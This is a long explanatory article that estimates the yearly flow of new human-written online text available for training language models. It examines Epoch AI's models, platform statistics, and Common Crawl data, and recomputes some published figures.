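# How much new human-written text is added to the internet each year

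## What is being estimated and why it matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text, most of which people posted on the internet. Developers have made models more capable partly by training them on more of this text. The supply is limited, so forecasters of AI progress want to know how much text exists online and how much people add each year. Researchers estimate the yearly addition indirectly, from the number of internet users, what people post on large platforms, and the size of web archives and search indexes. Their estimates range from tens to hundreds of trillions of words.

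The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the supply of text with the growth of training datasets in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they rewrote with new methods in 2024. The 2022 version measures text in words and the 2024 version in tokens, the units that a language model reads. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The researchers ran three common tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens) over 1,000 web pages and got between 4.2 and 4.4 characters per token. An average word in the same collection takes up 5.5 characters, including the space, so a token is about 0.8 of a word. This ratio applies to English web prose and differs for other kinds of text. With GPT-4's tokenizer, a token holds 4.4 characters of web text but only 2.1 of modern Chinese poetry.

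The stock is all the text online at a given moment. The flow is the new text people post in one year, before subtracting what disappeared. Net growth is the change in the stock over the year, or the flow minus the losses, and authors usually give it as a percentage of the stock. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They doubt that buying text on that scale would make economic sense, which leaves developers dependent on what people post anyway.

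### Three meanings of growth

Imagine a small web, with everything in trillions of tokens.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Flow (newly posted) | 100 | 110 |
| Disappeared | 40 | 42 |
| Stock on 31 December | 1,060 | 1,128 |

A fair answer to how much this web grew in the first year could be "100 trillion tokens", which is the flow, or "6%", which is the net growth of the stock. The flow itself grew by 10%, because people posted 110 trillion tokens in the second year after 100 trillion in the first. If they had instead posted 100 trillion again in the second year, the flow would not have grown, but the stock would still have risen by about 5.5%. If 100 trillion tokens had disappeared in the first year, the stock would not have grown at all, even though people wrote 100 trillion new tokens.

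Stocks and flows are easy to confuse in real figures. When Villalobos and colleagues discuss how fast the web might be growing, they cite a 2.6% yearly rise in the number of Wikipedia pages and a 24% rise in global internet traffic in 2016. The number of Wikipedia pages is a stock, but traffic is a flow and most of it isn't text, so a 24% rise in traffic is compatible with almost any growth in the stock of writing.

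### Which text counts

Forecasters need a narrower category than "text added to the internet." The text must be new, human-written, online and available for training, and each condition excludes a good deal of what is written.

"New" here means newly posted, so a novel from 1890 counts if a library scans and uploads it this year. A website that moves to a new domain does not count, because only the addresses of its documents have changed. Duplicates can make up most of a count unless they are removed. People reportedly receive over 300 billion emails a day, or roughly 100 trillion a year, but most are probably advertisements and newsletters sent to many recipients. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% are unique and that these average 50 words. The 10% assumption alone reduces the estimated yearly total for email from 6,250 trillion tokens to 625 trillion.

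Only text written by people counts, so a product description composed by a chatbot is excluded even if it is new and anyone can read it. In 2024 OpenAI alone was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion words (about 46 trillion tokens) a year. Much of that presumably never left people's chat windows, but whatever they pasted onto web pages was added to the stock of online text. Developers try to filter some of it out. The Chinese company DeepSeek screened the web data for its 2026 model V4 against "batched auto-generated and templated content", according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

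A paper diary doesn't count because it isn't online, and nor does nearly everything people say aloud. The volume of excluded speech is far larger than the rest. The 2022 version of the Epoch paper included a highly theoretical model of recorded speech, which gave a stock of 146,000 trillion words, about 70 times the paper's estimate based on the number of internet users.

Availability for training is the hardest condition to apply. It excludes private text, such as a WhatsApp message to a friend. Meta's messaging apps were processing 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which Villalobos and colleagues convert into 165 trillion tokens a year. The total should be about 258 trillion. An average message of 5.66 words is 7.1 tokens long at 0.8 words per token, but they multiplied by 0.8 instead of dividing and got 4.5. The error doesn't affect their main forecast, which leaves out private messages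 because Epoch AI expects legal obstacles to using them and because they are spread across competing platforms.

Text that anyone can read may be off limits too. An audit by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues, described in a Nature feature in December 2024, examined the best and most heavily used web sources in three training datasets. The share of tokens that site owners had closed to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Availability also depends on who wants the text, since a social media company can train on posts that outsiders cannot collect. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that a single rich company such as Google could access about 100 trillion words, and all the technology companies together ten times as much. The correct figure for the available flow therefore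 varies with the developer and the rules that apply.

### How growth enters the forecast

Epoch's researchers wanted to know when training datasets would become as large as the stock. They begin with an estimate of the stock, S₀, and multiply it by (1 + g) for each year that passes, where g is net growth:

Sₙ = S₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

They let g range from 0% to 10%. They compare this with the growth of the datasets behind notable language models, which by their count had grown 2.4-fold a year. They give that trend equal weight with a second projection, in which dataset size rises with the square root of the computing power that developers use for training. When the projected dataset size reaches the size of the stock, a single training run would use all of it. In the 2024 version, they project that this will happen between 2026 and 2032.

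A simplified calculation shows how little g affects the date. Epoch AI estimates an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which excludes text too poor to train on and gives extra weight to text that a model can usefully train on more than once. That is 20 times the 15 trillion tokens Meta's Llama 3 used in 2024. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year and the stock does not grow, they reach the size of the stock in 3.4 years. This takes 3.8 years with g at 10%, and 4.3 years with g at 20%, twice the top of Epoch AI's range.

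Villalobos and colleagues make a similar check over a longer period. If the stock's annual growth rate, g, were 20% instead of 10% for ten years, the stock would multiply by 1.2¹⁰, or 6.19, instead of 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59. It would end up 2.39 times as large as it would at 10% growth, a gain of 0.38 orders of magnitude. Datasets grew by the same factor in one year, so doubling the web's growth rate for a decade would provide enough text to continue that trend for about one more year.

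Epoch AI's latest figure, published with a table of models running to August 2025, is higher still: language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, or about 0.57 orders of magnitude. At that pace, the extra decade of growth would cover eight months of growth in datasets.

Uncertainty about the size of the stock matters much more. The 90% interval around the 300 trillion tokens runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, a factor of ten, and Pablo Villalobos told Nature that a stock ten times larger would allow around three more years of scaling. Dividing one order of magnitude by 0.38 per year gives a similar figure of 2.6 years, or a little more if the stock keeps growing in the meantime.

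All of this assumes that datasets will keep growing quickly, which is less clear from the figures published since 2025. The Epoch AI table lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025. A year later, DeepSeek reported just over 32 trillion for V4. The table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day. Several leading developers do not publish the size of their datasets, so Qwen3 and V4 alone cannot establish a plateau. Still, a plateau would greatly change the results of the sensitivity check. If datasets grew by only 20% a year from Llama 3's size, they would take 34 years to catch a stock growing at 10% and would never catch one growing at 20%.

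### "But one internet"

Some people in the field think the yearly addition is too small to matter. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of this view at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver on 13 December 2024. Sutskever said that computing power was growing but "the data is not growing, because we have but one internet", according to the Reuters report *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024). Sutskever concluded that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text, would "unquestionably end" in its present form. The Verge's account, excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2024), quotes Sutskever as saying "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." A longer quotation in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable,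 warns former OpenAI chief scientist* compares data to a fossil fuel that developers have now used up.

The remark holds up well as a comparison of growth rates. The supply of text grows by at most 10% a year, so it cannot keep pace with datasets that more than double, and the sensitivity check suggests that it would still fall behind even if g were seriously underestimated. Under the scaling law that Epoch uses, a hundredfold increase in computing power requires only ten times as much text, but at 10% a year the supply takes 24 years to grow that much.

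Taken literally, "not growing" means no net growth, which might be true, because zero is at the bottom of Epoch's range. But even if the web loses as much text as it gains, it can still receive an enormous amount of new writing, and a developer who keeps copies of deleted pages will have more text every year. The comparison with fossil fuel also fails, because people add new text every day. The amount they add is not obviously small compared with the amount used to train models. One estimate from platform statistics puts the new text at 180 to 500 trillion tokens a year. Much of that would fail at least one of the conditions above, but Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in total. Even 5% growth in an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would add 15 trillion, as many as Llama 3 was trained on.

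The sensitivity check also concerns only the date at which the curves cross. Before that date, g hardly matters because developers can expand their datasets with text that people wrote over decades. After it, they have used up that backlog, and Villalobos and colleagues project that datasets will grow only as fast as the stock itself. For a developer who still relied on public human text, the supply would then double in about seven years if g were 10% a year, but in 35 years if g were 2%.

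## Estimates from the number of internet users

One way to estimate the flow is to start with the people who write it. Villalobos and colleagues multiply three quantities:

flow = world population × share online × output per person

They take the population from United Nations projections. For the share of people online, they fit an S-curve, which climbs slowly at first, speeds up, and levels off as it nears 100%. They acknowledge that output per person varies between countries and over time, but assume it is the same every year because measuring the variation would be too complex.

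### The 2022 estimate

The 2022 version assumes that the average internet user writes between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year. With about five billion people online, that makes 50 to 500 trillion words a year, or roughly 60 to 625 trillion tokens.

The range is an educated guess. The researchers note in a footnote that a person who sends five ten-word text messages a day writes almost 20,000 words a year, and that a professional writer can finish a 100,000-word book in six months. Text messages are private, however, so the first example is little help in estimating how much people post where a developer could collect it.

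The paper uses this model to derive a stock of 2.01 × 10¹⁵ words (2,010 trillion), growing by 8.14% a year. Multiplying the two gives a flow of about 164 trillion words a year, or about 33,000 for each of five billion users. That is close to 31,600, the geometric midpoint of the assumed range. The published stock and growth rate are therefore consistent with the assumption about output, but they aren't separate evidence for it.

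### The 2024 formula

The 2024 version replaces the guess with a total based on platform statistics, 180 to 500 trillion tokens for 2024. That year, 5.8 billion people were online, according to *Measuring digital development* (2025), a report by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. The total is equivalent to 25,000 to 69,000 words per user, well within the range the researchers had assumed two years earlier.

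To get from one year's flow to the stock, they work out how much people wrote in every earlier year and add it all up:

S(y) = D × ∫ [H(x) × σ(0.15 × (x − 2016))] ÷ [H(2024) × σ(0.15 × (2024 − 2016))] dx, for x from 1950 to y

- S(y) is the stock in year y.
- D is the text that people posted in the reference year, 2024.
- H(x) is the world population in year x.
- σ is the S-curve, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives the share of people online.
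- 2016 is the midpoint of the curve, when the share online is 50%.
- 0.15 sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers chose it to fit the historical data.
- The integral adds up the years from 1950, when the share online was practically zero.

The fraction inside the integral is the number of internet users in year x divided by the number in 2024. On the curve, 50% of the population was online in 2016 and 77% in 2024, and the population was about 7% smaller in 2016. The fraction for 2016 is 0.6, so in the model, people posted 60% as much text in 2016 as in 2024.

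The result is a stock of 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. The estimate includes the deep web, which search engines cannot reach and which contains most of what people post on Facebook and Instagram. Villalobos and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound on the indexed web and use it to check their main estimate. The formula also counts everything people have ever posted, including pages that have since gone offline, so it overstates how much text exists today.

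### Output per person cancels out

Suppose that everyone had written twice as much in every year. The flow would double and so would the stock, leaving the flow as a percentage of the stock unchanged. In the formula, D multiplies both and cancels. Writing U(x) for the number of internet users in year x, what remains is:

flow ÷ stock = U(y) ÷ ∫ U(x) dx

This growth rate is the number of users this year divided by all the years that people have spent as internet users so far. The 8.14% in the 2022 version depends only on the history of user numbers, not on how much anyone writes. The same percentage would apply to anything else that users produce at a constant rate. The 2022 paper also assumes that people upload images at a constant rate.

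Evaluating the 2024 formula with UN population figures gives a flow of 8.7% of the stock in 2024, or 7.9% if the population is constant. At 8.7%, the stock equals about 11.5 years of writing at the 2024 rate. A flow of 300 trillion tokens, the geometric midpoint of 180 and 500 trillion, would then imply a stock of 3,450 trillion, compared with 3,100 trillion in the paper. Leaving out the text written in 2024 lowers the implied stock to about 3,150 trillion. Either way, the model's growth rate is near the top of Epoch AI's range of 0% to 10%, and accounting for lost pages would lower it.

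### The test on Reddit

Villalobos and colleagues checked the shape of their model against the number of monthly posts on Reddit, a public discussion site. They fitted an exponential, an S-curve, and the product of the two to the data. The product resembles their full model, which multiplies a growing population by the rising share of people who are online.

The product fitted best. An exponential keeps growing at the same rate, so it misses the slowdown in Reddit's growth, while an S-curve eventually stops growing. On a linear scale, the product follows the recent years much more closely than the other two, though all three look reasonable on a logarithmic scale.

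This is weak support for the model. The product has more parameters than either of its parts, and it becomes a plain S-curve if the exponential growth rate is zero, so it could hardly have fitted worse than the S-curve alone. Reddit's growth also reflects how popular Reddit became, which may not follow the number of people online. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe posts and comments on the site as growing "close to linearly since 2011", which differs from all three curves. Monthly posts are the number of users multiplied by posts per user, so a curve fitted to the total cannot show that posts per user stayed constant, which is the assumption that most needs testing.

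### Text written by experts

The 2022 version uses a different model for what the researchers call high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and computer code. Professionals write much of this text, and the researchers assume that it grows with the world economy, at 4% to 5% a year, instead of with the number of internet users.

One estimate of the stock of high-quality text starts with three of its parts. Digitized books contain 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words and papers 0.6 to 1 trillion. The figure for public code is much less certain, at 0.3 to 4.2 trillion "words". If these three make up 30% to 50% of all high-quality text, as they do in existing training datasets, the total is about 9 trillion words.

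Growth of 4% to 5% on that stock adds 0.36 to 0.45 trillion words a year, so a forecaster who thinks that only expert writing is useful for training should expect under half a trillion new words a year. The internet-users model gives a flow about 400 times as large, although its growth rate is only about twice as high. The 2024 version uses a much lower quality standard, under which 10% to 40% of web text is good enough once duplicates are removed.

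### Is output per person constant?

Villalobos and colleagues cite the roughly constant number of tweets per user on Twitter (now X) as evidence that output per user is steady. They argue that web growth of more than 10% a year would require the average user to create far more pages over time, but this confuses growth in the total amount of text with growth in the amount added each year. Even with constant output per user, their own formula has the total growing by more than 10% in 2016, because so many users were new.

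The tweet data come from the GDELT Project's *Visualizing Twitter's Evolution 2012-2020* (2020), an analysis of a random 1% sample of tweets. GDELT divided each day's tweets by the number of people who tweeted that day. This average excludes people who only read Twitter, so it could hold steady even if most users stopped posting. About half of the tweets were retweets, which add no new text.

GDELT's measurements of original text are more useful here. After removing retweets, usernames and links, it found 11 gigabytes of text on a typical day in 2019, slightly less than in January 2012. The total was much higher in 2013, at about 20.5 gigabytes a day, according to Good Authority's *Twitter users mostly retweet politicians and celebrities. That's a big change*. The GDELT Project's update, *Visualizing A Decade Of Twitter's Evolution* (2022), found 13.1 gigabytes a day in late 2022, still around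 the 2012 level, even though the number of tweets per user who tweeted had been rising for three years.

The model depends on output per internet user, and its S-curve shows the share of people online doubling from 35% in 2012 to 71% in 2022. The average internet user was therefore contributing less than half as much original text to Twitter by 2022. People may have moved their writing to other platforms, which data from a single site can't rule out.

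The sharpest fall is on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) counted the questions and answers people posted each week. The number fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and then to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

To separate ChatGPT's effect from the decline that had already begun, researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at, and the other two served programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI didn't offer it. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 16% on average, and by about 25% towards the end of the period. Votes on new posts didn't change, which suggests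 that the site was losing good posts as well as bad ones.

The decline has continued. *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (PPC Land, 2026) reports a fall of more than 99% from the monthly peak of 207,204 in March 2014. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that basic questions shrank from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later. Programmers presumably now type those questions into a chatbot, where the text is private.

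Stack Overflow is far too small to affect the global total. Even if each of its 60,000 weekly posts in 2022 had been 1,000 words long, they would have totaled about 3 billion words a year, or 0.002% of the 164 trillion in the 2022 estimate. Its decline matters only if people are abandoning other public sites in the same way. There is a hint of this on GitHub, where programmers share code. *Coding Alone?*, a study from May 2026, found a weaker link than before between how much developers produce and how much they take part in public discussion and review. But Han and colleagues cite earlier work that found no comparable decline on social sites such as Reddit.

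Surveys can cover many platforms at once. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, interviewed 7,533 adults in late 2025 and reported the results in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). Of those who used social media, 49% said they actively posted, shared or commented, down from 61% in 2024. Some participants in a smaller companion study had stopped posting, and others preferred posts that soon disappear.

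If output per user fell in the same proportion, it would be down by a fifth. The true fall is probably smaller, because people who stop posting tend to have posted little. Ofcom also changed its survey method between the two years and calls the trend only indicative, and Britain may not be typical. Together with the Twitter figures, though, the survey suggests that constant output per user is more a convenient assumption than an established fact. If that assumption is wrong, the model probably overstates how fast the flow is growing.

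### Slowing growth in users

ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, are online in 2026, up from 6.1 billion in 2025. Multiplying 6.3 billion users by the 2022 assumption about output per user gives 63 to 630 trillion words a year. Scaling up the 2024 figure by the growth in users gives roughly 195 to 540 trillion tokens.

The model's S-curve is somewhat too high, with 82% of people online in 2026. This hardly affects the flow, because the model uses the curve only to compare other years with 2024. The number of users grows by about 8% from 2024 to 2026 in the model, compared with about 9% in ITU's figures.

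The number of users is now growing by about 3% a year, whereas the S-curve gives a rate above 8% for 2016. Slower growth doesn't reduce the flow of new text, but it limits how much the flow can increase. If everyone still offline joined and wrote as much as the average user, the flow would rise by 32%, and after that it could grow only with the population. The actual increase could well be smaller, because most new users will come from poorer countries. In high-income countries 93% of people are already online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. A mobile subscription in low-income countries carries about a sixth as much data, so people there may also post less.

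The stock of text keeps growing, so each year's new text becomes a smaller percentage of it. If people kept posting at the 2024 rate and no text were lost, new text would fall from 8.7% of the stock in 2024 to about 4.7% in 2034.

The number of users is growing so slowly that a fall of about 3% a year in output per person would be enough to stop the flow of new text from growing. If output per person had dropped by a fifth, as a literal reading of Ofcom's survey would suggest, user growth at the current rate would take nearly seven years to make up the loss.

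## Estimates from platform statistics

The user model in the 2024 paper starts from the amount of text people posted in one recent year, which its formula then projects into other years. Villalobos and colleagues get that amount from statistics about large platforms, in two steps:

text on the platforms = posts per year × tokens per post, added up over the platforms

flow = text on the platforms ÷ the platforms' share of all new text online

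Researchers can estimate how much text people add to the internet each year by dividing the amount posted on one platform by that platform's share of all new text. For example, if people post 2 trillion tokens a year on a site that hosts 4% of all new text, they post 50 trillion across the whole internet. Companies publish some of the numbers needed to estimate the amount posted on their platforms. A platform's share of all new text is much harder to find out, and researchers mostly have to assume it.

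### Speech, tweets and blogs in 2022

The 2022 version uses three sources:

- YouTube users were uploading about 500 hours of video a minute. If 5% to 50% of it contains speech, at 9,000 words an hour, that makes 0.13 to 1.3 trillion words a year.
- Twitter users were posting 500 million tweets a day. At 10 to 50 words each, the paper gives 2 to 20 trillion words a year.
- Bloggers were publishing about 7.5 million posts a day. At 100 to 1,000 words each, the paper gives 0.2 to 2 trillion words a year.

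The top figure for Twitter is wrong, because 500 million tweets a day at 50 words each come to about 9 trillion words a year. The other figures are roughly right.

The researchers assume that these three sources account for 5% to 40% of the whole internet, and estimate a total of 8.9 to 110 trillion words a year. Combining the extremes of every range, with the Twitter figure corrected, gives a wider range of 5.5 to 260 trillion. The published range is presumably narrower because they treated the inputs as probability distributions, and the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once.

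The same method gives a median stock of 441 trillion words, growing by 8.14% a year. That implies about 36 trillion new words a year, less than a quarter of the 164 trillion from the internet-users model. The two models have the same growth rate only because both take it from the number of internet users.

### Reworking the 2024 inputs

In the 2024 version, the researchers estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens that year, or 144 to 400 trillion words. The low end is above the top of the 2022 range. An appendix gives inputs for four platforms, and separately for messages and email. The last column of the table below shows the product of those inputs.

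| | Printed inputs | Stated (trillion tokens a year) | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3 billion users, each writing 1 post of 60 tokens and 5 comments of 26 tokens a month | 10 | 6.8 |
| Instagram | 66,000 posts a minute, 8 to 16 tokens each | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Twitter | 300 million users, 1.3 posts a day, 7 tokens each | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reddit | 60,000 posts of 48 tokens and 500,000 comments of 21 tokens a day | 0.075 | 0.005 |
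| **Four platforms** | | **12.4** | **8.1 to 8.4** |
| Meta's messaging apps | 100 billion messages a day, 5.66 words each | 165 | 258 |
| Email | 300 billion a day, 10% unique, 50 words each | 625 | 684 |

Only the Facebook mistake has much effect on the four-platform total, accounting for about 3 trillion of the 4 trillion tokens by which the total falls after correction. In the text of the Instagram entry, the researchers also convert 66,000 posts a minute into "about 100 million per year", which is actually the number per day.

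The stated figures for Facebook and Twitter are about 1.5 times the recomputed ones, and so is Instagram's if its posts average 16 tokens. Three unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to match so closely. The researchers may have applied a conversion that the appendix doesn't mention. If so, the stated totals could be right and the printed inputs incomplete.

Correcting the word-to-token conversion adds 93 trillion tokens to the figure for messages, an increase more than seven times the stated total for all four platforms. The email figure rises only because 300 billion emails a day comes to 110 trillion a year, instead of the 100 trillion the researchers round it to.

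Reddit has the largest relative error, a factor of 15. The paper's total of 75 billion tokens a year is about right, but its printed numbers of posts and comments are far too low. In a stock-market filing, Reddit reported an average of 1.2 million posts and 7.5 million comments a day in 2023. At the paper's 48 tokens per post and 21 per comment, that makes 78 billion tokens a year.

Reddit has grown since then. A member of its safety policy team, ailewu, reported 2.2 billion posts and comments for July to December 2025, or about 12 million a day, in *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*. That daily rate is 37% higher than in 2023, a much faster rise than in the number of internet users. The running totals are consistent with this growth. Reddit reported over 17 billion posts and comments by the end of 2023 in the filing, and more than 25 billion by the end of March 2026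 on its investor page, an average of nearly 10 million a day in between. If posts and comments are still as long as the paper assumes, and the ratio of posts to comments is the same, Reddit now adds about 108 billion tokens a year, which is still barely 1% of the text on the four platforms.

### From 12 trillion to 180 trillion

The paper does not show how it derives its estimate of 180 to 500 trillion tokens across the internet from the 12.4 trillion on four platforms. The 2022 version refers readers to a public code repository, and Epoch AI lists one called data-stock, which it describes as "Models for data stocks and training dataset sizes".

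The range may come from scaling by traffic. The appendix gives Facebook 3.6% of global web traffic, Instagram 1.5%, Twitter 1.3% and Reddit 0.44%, a total of 6.84%. Dividing 12.4 trillion by 6.84% gives 181 trillion, almost exactly the low end of the range.

But adding the 165 trillion tokens of messages to the 12.4 trillion, without scaling, gives 177 trillion, which also rounds to 180 trillion. A match with the published figure is therefore poor evidence of how the researchers reached it. In the first calculation, about 93% of the text is on websites they did not count, whereas in the second, about 93% is private messages, which their main forecast leaves out.

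The high end of 500 trillion is harder to explain, because the same count gives that total only if the four platforms hold just 2.5% of all new text. In 2022 the researchers assumed a share of at least 5% for a different set of platforms that did not include Facebook or Instagram.

If the low end of the range, 181 trillion, was scaled by traffic, the recomputed platform figures would lower it to about 120 trillion. The original figure would then be 50% too high, and so would anything calculated from it, including the stock in the user model.

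### Traffic as a measure of writing

Scaling by traffic assumes that a site with 1% of the internet's visits also has 1% of its new text. The appendix contains the means to test this, because each platform's text divided by its own share of traffic should give the same total for the whole internet. The results, in trillions of tokens a year, are:

- Facebook: 10 ÷ 3.6% = 278
- Twitter: 1.5 ÷ 1.3% = 115
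- Instagram: 0.8 ÷ 1.5% = 53
- Reddit: 0.075 ÷ 0.44% = 17

The highest estimate is 16 times the lowest. Villalobos and colleagues do the same division for the stock of existing text and get totals from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook. They expect these totals to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

They combine the four stocks with a geometric mean, which gives each platform equal weight, to get 760 trillion tokens. The same method gives 73 trillion tokens a year for the flows, about 40% of the 180 trillion. The 181 trillion comes from pooling the platforms before dividing, which gives Facebook far more weight than the other three. Neither method is clearly correct, but with an assumption this weak, the choice between them changes the answer more than all the errors in the platform figures do.

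The choice between a pooled total and a geometric mean also affects which errors matter. The inputs printed for Reddit, if correct, would halve the geometric mean but barely change the pooled total.

Traffic is a doubtful guide to how much people write because it mostly reflects reading and watching. By the paper's figures, Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Baidu, a Chinese search engine, receive a third of global web traffic. Google, YouTube and Baidu alone receive about 27%, and most of their visitors search or watch videos. If people wrote nothing on those three sites, the estimate of 181 trillion would fall to about 132 trillion.

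Scaling from social networks, where posts are short and visits are frequent, could instead give too low a total. A news site or a technical manual may publish thousands of words for each reader, and the internet has many small sites of this kind.

### An independent count

The blog Educating Silicon published an estimate of all the world's text in 2024. It gives some amounts per day and others as accumulated totals, so the table shows them in tokens per year, converted at 0.8 words per token.

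| Trillion tokens a year | Villalobos and colleagues, recomputed | Educating Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Facebook | 6.8 | about 10 |
| Instant messages | 258 | 267 |
| Email | 684 | 251 |

The two Twitter figures agree because they use similar inputs. Educating Silicon starts with 500 million tweets a day, subtracts a quarter for bots, and assumes about six words per tweet, based on the 33-character average Twitter published in 2018. The blogger suspected that this average was too short and sampled tweets from a personal feed, which averaged 31.6 words. At that length, Twitter would add 5.4 trillion tokens a year instead of 1.0 trillion. One person's feed isn't a representative sample, but Twitter has raised its length limits since 2018, so the true figure may well be higher than either estimate.

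The two Facebook estimates are close mostly by luck. The blog Educating Silicon uses a company statement that Facebook had 2 trillion searchable posts in 2015, which implies 0.9 posts per user per day. That is about 27 times the rate Villalobos and colleagues assume, which is one post per user per month. But they assume posts nearly three times as long and include comments, which the blog leaves out. The blog extrapolates to 6 trillion posts by 2024. The extra 4 trillion posts, at 17.5 words each, average about 10 trillion tokens a year over the nine years. The blogger thinks this estimate could be too high because people seem to post less on Facebook than they used to.

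The blog counts 140 billion messages a day on Meta's apps in 2023, 45 billion on WeChat, and smaller numbers on Apple's and Snapchat's services. It then halves the total of about 200 billion, on the grounds that companies probably count messages received. A message to a group chat with ten other members would count as ten, although somebody wrote it only once. Villalobos and colleagues count only Meta's apps and don't halve the number, and they also use 100 billion messages a day. If Meta's figure refers to messages received, halving it would reduce their corrected total from 258 to 129 trillion tokens.

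The email estimates differ because they assume different shares of unique emails. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% of the 300 billion emails sent each day are unique, which gives 30 billion. Educating Silicon starts with 350 billion, removes 85% as spam, and removes three quarters of the rest because one email often goes to several people. That leaves 11 billion, or about two a day for the average internet user. The blog miscalculates 15% of 350 billion as 45 billion instead of 52.5 billion. Correcting this raises its yearly total from 251 to about 300 trillion tokens, still less than half of the other estimate. Two emails a day is a plausible number for an average person to write, whereas the 10% assumption implies more than five.

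The blog also covers platforms that the 2024 paper leaves out. Weibo, a Chinese site, has about as many users as Twitter, but the blog puts its average post at 38 words, which implies about 3.6 trillion tokens a year, more than Twitter, Instagram and Reddit combined. TikTok users post 70 billion videos a year. If 18% contain speech, as the blog assumes, transcripts would add about another 1.4 trillion tokens. A count based on four American platforms therefore misses a lot of text, and scaling by traffic corrects for this only crudely.

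### Public and private text

A platform count depends most on whether it includes private text. Even using the lower estimate for email, messages and email total over 500 trillion tokens a year. This is about 60 times what people post on the four platforms, and more than the top of the published range for the whole internet.

There are good reasons to leave private text out. Villalobos and colleagues regard legal obstacles and competition between platforms as the main barriers to using it, and they add that nobody has properly documented how useful messages are for training. The blog Educating Silicon calls private data "clearly off limits to responsible private actors", though not necessarily to intelligence agencies. According to the blog, developers might find a way to train on private text without exposing it, but the consequences of a mistake would probably deter large companies.

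Posts on social networks are a less clear case because Facebook and Instagram, which account for 87% of the stated four-platform total, usually require an account and limit what outsiders can see. These posts give Meta about 7 trillion tokens of internal data a year, nearly half the size of Llama 3's training dataset. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had boasted that the company's collection was larger than Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but Meta reportedly used no user data for Llama 3, according to Educating Silicon. Most other developers have access to something closer to the 1.1 trillion tokens a year on Twitter and Reddit, if they can get permission to use them.

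Reddit uses contracts and lawsuits to control who can use its text. PBS News reported that in October 2025 Reddit sued the AI company Perplexity AI and three other defendants over what it called "industrial-scale" scraping of its users' comments. Google and OpenAI have agreements with Reddit for its data. In an investor question-and-answer session summarized by Dolphin Research, Reddit's management said these agreements were developing into closer product partnerships, and that the company removes anything it considers bot content before sharing data. A developer with such an agreement gets text that Reddit has screened for human authorship, while a developer without one may have to leave the same public comments out of its count.

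## Evidence from web crawls and search indexes

Web crawls offer a more direct method than counting users or posts, which requires an assumption about how much text is on the sites nobody counted. A crawler collects pages from all over the public web, and researchers can measure the text on them. The main source is Common Crawl, an archive that adds a sample of about two billion web pages roughly every month. Its crawler doesn't log in to websites, so the archive leaves out private text and most of what people post on the big social networks.

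### New pages in Common Crawl

In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues used Common Crawl for one of their estimates of how much text is added to the internet each year. Each crawl contained 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed text, and about half the web addresses in it were new to the archive, so they assumed that half the text was new too. They calculated that this came to about 160 terabytes of decompressed text a year, and estimated that 8.3 to 44 trillion words, or 10 to 55 trillion tokens, were added each year.

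In the same model, the archive's total grows by 16.7% a year, faster than the total in any of the paper's other models of text. This rate doesn't measure the growth of the web, because even an archive that adds the same amount of text every year grows by a sixth, or 16.7%, once it holds six years' worth, and more slowly after that.

The assumption that half the addresses are new is out of date. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. The ten crawls from November 2025 to August 2026 each contained between 1.97 and 2.3 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's blog. The number of new addresses ranged from 479 million in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) to 783 million in *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl,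 2025). These announcements and those for November, February, April and May give an average of 650 million new addresses per crawl, or about 30% of the pages.

The compressed text of the August crawl takes up about 3,000 bytes per page. If compression shrinks text to a little over 40% of its original size, a page holds about 7,000 bytes. At 4 bytes per token, the flow into the archive is then:

650 million pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token × 12 crawls ≈ 14 trillion tokens a year

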